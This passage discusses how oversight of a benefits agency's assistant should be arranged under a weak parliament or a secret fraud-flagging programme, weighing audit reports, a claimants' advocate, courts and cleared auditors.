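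A weak parliament would change the choice differently. If the governing majority ignores audit reports, the audit office loses its main way to press the agency. The advocate's power to freeze debts and claimants' access to the courts then become more important. Audit reports should be published automatically so that claimants' lawyers can use them as evidence. Metzger's argument is a reason not to move all the oversight inside the agency in such a country, because the advocate would also have fewer allies if the agency turned on her.

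If the assistant also supplied information to a secret fraud programme, claimants wouldn't know the programme had flagged them, so the advocate and the ombudsman would learn very little from complaints. The government would then need auditors with security clearance and a permanent right to draw their own samples of flagged cases. They could give the full results to a closed parliamentary committee and still publish how many innocent people the programme had flagged. The advocate would need to know when a flag was holding up someone's payment, even if she couldn't tell the claimant why.
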